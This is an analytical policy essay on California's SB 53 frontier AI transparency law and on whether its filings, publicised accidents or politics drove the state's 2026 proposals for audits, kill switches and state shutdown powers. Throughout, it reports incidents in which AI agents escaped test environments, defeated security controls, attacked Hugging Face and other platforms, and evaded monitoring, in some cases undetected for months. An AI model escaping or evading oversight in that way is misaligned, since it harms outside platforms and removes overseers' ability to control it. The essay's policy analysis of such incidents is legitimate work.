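*California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it covered all large models regardless of how risky they were. No accident prompted his veto. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had signed a law requiring Cal OES to expand its work on threats from generative AI (Governor of California, 2024). Cal OES therefore had a role in AI policy a year before SB 53 gave it any reports.

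The expert report influenced SB 53. When the draft came out in March 2025, Scott Wiener told CalMatters that it might shape his bill. Jackson reports that between the draft and the final version in June, developers disclosed "capability jumps" in areas relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that the experts added this to their case for safeguards. This is the best-documented instance of developers' information entering Californian AI policy, and no frontier AI law then in force had required these disclosures.

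The bill became weaker even as the evidence grew more alarming. A California Assembly committee approved an earlier version by ten votes to none, before the sponsors made concessions to opponents. Legislators knew at least as much about the risks in September 2025 as they had in the spring, but they had changed their estimate of how much the industry and the governor would accept.

Neither SB 53's filings nor accidents led to Illinois's audit requirement. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Evidently, a government can adopt a stricter rule without new information prompting it.

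### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), also had concerns about SB 53. A month after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation. In early September, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, the company called for mandatory national safety requirements and reversed its opposition to four California bills, two of which Newsom signed the next day.

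Those two bills had already passed the Legislature, so OpenAI's change of mind came too late to win votes there. But the change may have made it easier for the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047 after industry objections, to sign them.

OpenAI pointed to models that had escaped human control during testing. The simplest explanation is that its own accident persuaded it to support the California bill, but it also had less principled reasons. Fifteen state attorneys general were demanding answers, and a company that expects regulation benefits from helping to write it. The rules it asked for may also have suited it better than its rivals. Cobo's *OpenAI Backs California AI Safety Bill It Previously Opposed* (2026), a news item on a software vendor's website and so a weak source, describes a review by a group called Guidelight AI Standards of five developers' plans for containing rogue models.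 OpenAI scored highest, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

None of these explanations involves information from SB 53. OpenAI did not need a report to Cal OES to find out what its own agents had done. But the law affected the form of OpenAI's request, because the company could ask to amend a rule it was already following.

AI Central objects that the companies whose engineering caused the accident largely wrote the response to it, and that the remedies they favour, such as audits and embedded evaluators, cost small developers proportionately more than large ones. It also argues that these remedies do not address how developers isolate their test environments. This last criticism applies best to OpenAI's September proposals. It applies less well to OpenAI's August request, which concerned conduct during testing, and least well to California's November proposals, which would require independently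 verified plans for containing and shutting down a model.

### The September order

California Governor Newsom gave his reasons in *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed on 18 September 2026. He cited "revelations" of apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and of AI agents that had defeated security controls and hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". He wrote that these revelations had led many Americans and some company leaders to call for slower development and stricter regulation. He described SB 53 as an achievement to build on but did not credit it with supplying any of this information.

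He told state agencies to assess four changes:

- embedding independent verification organisations in large developers' laboratories;
- having such organisations verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control, including "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers".

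"Reported" here almost certainly means reported in the press or by the companies themselves, because Cal OES had told legislators five weeks earlier that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

The timing also suggests that accidents prompted the order. SB 53 had been in force for 196 days when Hugging Face announced the break-in, and Newsom's order followed 64 days later. His previous AI order, in March 2026, mainly concerned how the state buys and uses the technology. By then some developers would have been due to file their first summaries of internal risk.

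The new auditor laws have a history that predates the incidents. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from January 2029 and to meet independence standards. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that legislators had been moving towards a consensus in favour of testing for several years before the incidents. The laws do not yet require any developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although an audit can help a company limit its legal liability. Newsom's order brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

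### "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond"

The Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, wrote the report that Governor Newsom had ordered. It consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Rob Reich, who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. When he announced the report, Newsom said the main reasons for it were dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and developers' efforts to use AI to create new AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of what the wider disclosure rules would cover. No account of the report by the governor's office or the press attributes a finding to an SB 53 filing.

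If officials had learned something new from developers' filings, their proposals should include ideas that nobody had put forward before SB 53. The table lists the main proposals, mostly as CalMatters describes them, with their earlier versions.

| Proposal, November 2026 | Earlier version | Relation to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider range of reportable incidents | SB 1047; July 2025 draft of SB 53 | Amends it |
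| Critical incidents reported within 48 hours | 72 hours in SB 1047, New York and Illinois | Amends it |
| Independent testing against state standards | Audits in SB 1047 and Illinois; expert report of 2025 | Adds a check on its frameworks |
| Licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by the state | SB 813 and AB 1405, without assignment | Separate |
| Proven ability to shut a model down | SB 1047 | New duty |
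| State power to order a shutdown | None in these laws and bills | New power |
| Protection for contractors and former employees who report risks | Expert report of 2025 and early drafts of SB 53, for contractors | Amends it |
| Limits on AI that designs AI, and disclosure of the computing used for it | None in these laws and bills | New duty and power |

Most of the ideas on the list predate any filing. The filings could have made those ideas more urgent but cannot have been their source.

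If confidential information influenced the report anywhere, it was probably in the proposal on AI that designs AI. Developers send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, which should include the risks of using them for research. But companies had discussed this use of AI openly, so officials could have formed their concerns from public statements. The proposal would also require developers to disclose how much computing they devote to automating their research. The state would have less reason to ask for those figures if Cal OES already received usable ones.

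The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, because a shorter deadline has no effect if the developer has no duty to report. With both changes, the state might have learned about the agents' posts on the German wiki weeks before outside researchers published their findings.

Under the proposed shutdown power, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control of it, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, relaying Anadolu Agency). The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court, and the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. After each order, Cal OES would investigate and update its safety guidance. Auditors would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings.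 If legislators adopted these provisions, the investigations and audits would give the state more new facts than SB 53's short incident form does.

California has not yet adopted anything from the report. The Legislature was not due back until 7 December, and its members could not propose new bills before then. In September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special session, according to a CalMatters story carried by Jefferson Public Radio. In November, an auditing nonprofit called AVERI urged him to call one, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, told CalMatters that he would move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiener will not be in Sacramento to write the bill, because voters elected him to Congress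 in November.

### Filings, accidents or politics

California may have changed direction because officials learned from filings, because publicised accidents alarmed them, or because they came under political pressure. Each of these causes would have left different evidence.

If officials had learned from the filings, they would probably have described patterns across companies, or Cal OES would have recommended a change because of what it received. Neither has happened in public. Officials could have learned from incident reports confidentially, since the law lets Cal OES share them with the governor and Legislature, and Cal OES advised on the November report. But when legislators asked in August, the Cal OES representative gave no number, and the agency would have had good reason to mention a revealing incident report if it had received one. The reports may also contain too little detail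 to teach officials much. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche 2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

Accidents explain the timing of the order and the proposal to widen the definition of an incident. They explain the audit proposals less well, because people already supported audits before the accidents. They hardly explain the proposed limits on AI that designs AI, because the main incidents of 2026 involved agents escaping from tests.

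The public favoured mandatory testing before the industry became more open to regulation. In the spring of 2026, roughly three out of four Californians in a Carnegie survey said the government should require testing of advanced models, Jefferson Public Radio reports, but Newsom did not propose mandatory testing before the summer. After the accidents, OpenAI dropped its opposition to several bills and company leaders called for a slower pace. This made stricter rules less risky for a governor who worries about driving AI companies away.

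Newsom also had his own ambitions as a likely candidate for president in 2028. He launched the report in Washington, where the Los Angeles Times describes him as positioning himself as a leading watchdog over AI. A series of outages at airlines, banks and government agencies had unsettled the public that week, which gave the proposals a larger audience. Federal officials said these were unrelated technical failures. The outages cannot have caused the proposals, because Newsom had fixed the release date two months earlier.

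The most likely account combines the last two explanations. The accidents made a popular but dormant idea urgent and weakened opposition to it, and a governor with national ambitions had a reason to act on it. The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial, but it is much better than the evidence that filings played a role, which is currently only that Cal OES was present.

Defenders of the theory could object that 2026 was a bad year to test it, because routine filings had little chance to stand out among so many dramatic events in the news. In a quieter year, a summary showing a steady rise in attempts to evade monitoring might have been legislators' only warning. That may be so, but the theory then becomes a prediction about future years, and an incident definition that excluded the events of 2026 would probably exclude the quieter warnings too.

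### A text to amend and an office to instruct

SB 53 helped the drafters of the later proposals even apart from its filings. Newsom's order uses the terms "large frontier developers" and "critical safety incidents", which SB 53 had already defined. Developers already had to publish the frameworks that he wanted outsiders to verify. Officials also knew which agency would receive wider reports, and it had a portal and, since June, a specialist. Brookings predicted that transparency would create the "information infrastructure" for later AI policy, and so far California has used that infrastructure more than the information.

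Having the law in force also helped officials find a mistake in it. In August, Cal OES explained that the most alarming AI incident so far was not reportable, which exposed a flaw in the law's definition that critics had described only in the abstract. Newsom asked for a new definition 39 days later. The flaw would have been harder to find in a bill. If legislators had drafted their first incident rule in 2027, they might have made the same mistake and discovered it after the next accident.

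These benefits are easy to overstate. SB 1047 already had definitions, a wider incident category and a shutdown requirement, so drafters would have had a text to start from even if SB 53 had not passed. The mistake was also partly deliberate, because legislators narrowed the definition in September 2025 to satisfy opponents and knew this set a high bar for incident reports.

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, drawing on technological developments, international standards and the views of interested parties, according to the Governor of California (2025). Defenders would expect this procedure to turn filings into amendments. Newsom instead had a different agency and a new panel of experts do the work in two months. That was faster, and probably sensible in the circumstances, but it means that the law's first major revision did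 not come from its own annual procedure. The Legislature had noted in SB 53's findings that additional legislation might become necessary, as AGORA's copy shows.

### Whether a weak law becomes a ceiling

Critics who think SB 53 did harm have argued that other governments would see no need to go further than it did. Within two months of its signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against adopting it nationally, quoting the California expert report's statement that "Transparency alone is insufficient". The worry had some basis. Newsom's signing statement called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and in February 2026 Wiener told a Washington conference that it would make a good national standard.

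The best evidence for the objection comes from New York, where Governor Hochul's amendments replaced the legislature's broader definition of a safety incident with the one in California's SB 53. Without SB 53 as a model, she might have vetoed the bill or demanded other cuts, so it may not have been decisive, but it gave her a narrower definition that she could defend.

Illinois adopted the definition of an incident in California's SB 53 unchanged and added annual audits, which California had dropped. According to CSIS, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts are also converging on published safety frameworks. Similar laws save companies from following several sets of rules, but they also spread the same mistakes. If the states had used different definitions, one of them might have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, and the others could have learned from the comparison.

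Some supporters of light regulation want the law to stay as it is. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of SB 53's limited scope, but warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality that "buries insights into true risks" unless Cal OES analyses and shares them. The law's harshest critics also doubt that the filings are informative, but they would respond by asking much more of developers, whereas supporters of light regulation would ask less.

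The two main policy reports of autumn 2026 treat SB 53 as a beginning. Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency a starting point, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, say the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American AI governance. They also say that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, a significant concession from people who helped design the approach. They add that California's early choices will shape how it manages risks "for years to come". If so, early weaknesses could also last, which is much what critics fear.

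California's governor, who insisted on a modest bill in 2025, proposed much stronger rules about 14 months after signing it. The state has not enacted them, so the record currently consists of one law that stayed at SB 53's level, one that partly exceeded it, and one set of proposals.

### Federal preemption

Congress could also make a weak state law the ceiling for AI regulation. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. In June 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, Republicans in Congress were trying to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the attempt failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought a uniform national policy and discouraged state regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can direct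 federal agencies to oppose one. Unlike the order, the House proposal by Obernolte and Trahan could replace the three state laws.

Preemption could affect the information argument in two ways. If Congress preempted the state duties without replacing them, developers would stop filing, and Cal OES would lose a source of information just as its staff were learning to use it. If Congress instead adopted something like SB 53 as the national rule and barred the states from going further, the filings would continue, but only Congress could respond to them with stricter rules. They would have no value for a state legislature's decisions, even if they revealed serious risks.

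The push for preemption began before SB 53 and covered state AI laws of every kind, so SB 53 did not cause it. But SB 53 may have made a weak national rule easier to defend, because Congress can point out that California, home to many of the companies, thought the same rule sufficient. The November proposals reduce this risk a little, since Newsom now asks Washington to adopt the stronger framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America. A Congress determined to ban state rules could still model its law on the 2025 text and ignore the November proposals.

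Singer, Bateman and colleagues, however, expect California's experience to provide evidence for federal policy, and the state can at least tell Congress which parts of its reporting system failed. The main lesson so far is that the definition of an incident was too narrow. Congress would have to learn this from the record of California's hearings, because no published summary of filings includes it.

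### Whether California lost two years

SB 1047 would have required independent audits from January 2026. Under Newsom's accelerated timetable, the state will publish its criteria for approving verification organisations by May 2027. If legislators then made those organisations' audits compulsory in the ordinary 2027 session, the law would normally take effect in January 2028, a delay of about two years compared with SB 1047.

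The veto caused most of that delay, and defenders of SB 53 reasonably say that the law is not to blame for it. The Legislature had passed SB 1047 but could not realistically have overridden the veto, since it has not overridden one in more than four decades. The choice in 2025 was to accept a bill that Newsom would sign or hold out for a stronger one.

A simple calculation shows how good the chances of holding out would have needed to be. Let π be the chance that Newsom would have signed a strong bill in 2025 if legislators had refused to pass a weaker one. Let T be the number of years by which that would have brought the strong rules forward, and d the number of years by which the lack of SB 53 would have delayed them if he had refused. Holding out gains πT years on average and loses (1 − π)d, so the compromise was the faster route if

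π < d / (d + T)

If T is two years and SB 53 saves six months in enacting its successor, the compromise was better as long as the chance of getting the strong bill was below 20%. If it saves three months, the threshold is about 11%. If it saves nothing, holding out would have been at least as fast.

Newsom's behaviour suggests that π was low. He had vetoed a strong bill a year earlier, and Wiener later described working with him to find a text he would sign. But it is hard to argue that d was large, because the accidents created most of the urgency and SB 1047 already provided a draft. The calculation also leaves out any protection SB 53 provided in the meantime, which favours the compromise, and the possibility that legislators would have acted sooner if they had not thought the problem was being dealt with, which counts against it. On timing alone, the compromise looks defensible but not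 clearly better.

In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audit requirements could return under the next governor and said it was too soon to judge a law that had been in effect for only a month, according to Broadband Breakfast. On that schedule, California would have begun considering audits again in 2027 even without an accident. The accidents have probably brought forward a governor's support for audits by only a few months.

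Another drawback of the gradual approach lies outside frontier safety. An article in Tech Policy Press criticised the expert report of June 2025 for saying nothing substantial about legal liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm. It argued that by waiting for the report and then endorsing it, Newsom had stifled serious attempts at liability legislation for at least two years. CalMatters notes that the November 2026 report again covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children, although the report's writers argue that a system of trained auditors would later make those harms easier to assess.

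Anyone who estimates SB 53's net gain at zero should therefore count both what the law did and what the expert process displaced. But the law's defenders can fairly answer that liability bills also had powerful opponents, and that nobody has shown Newsom would have signed one.
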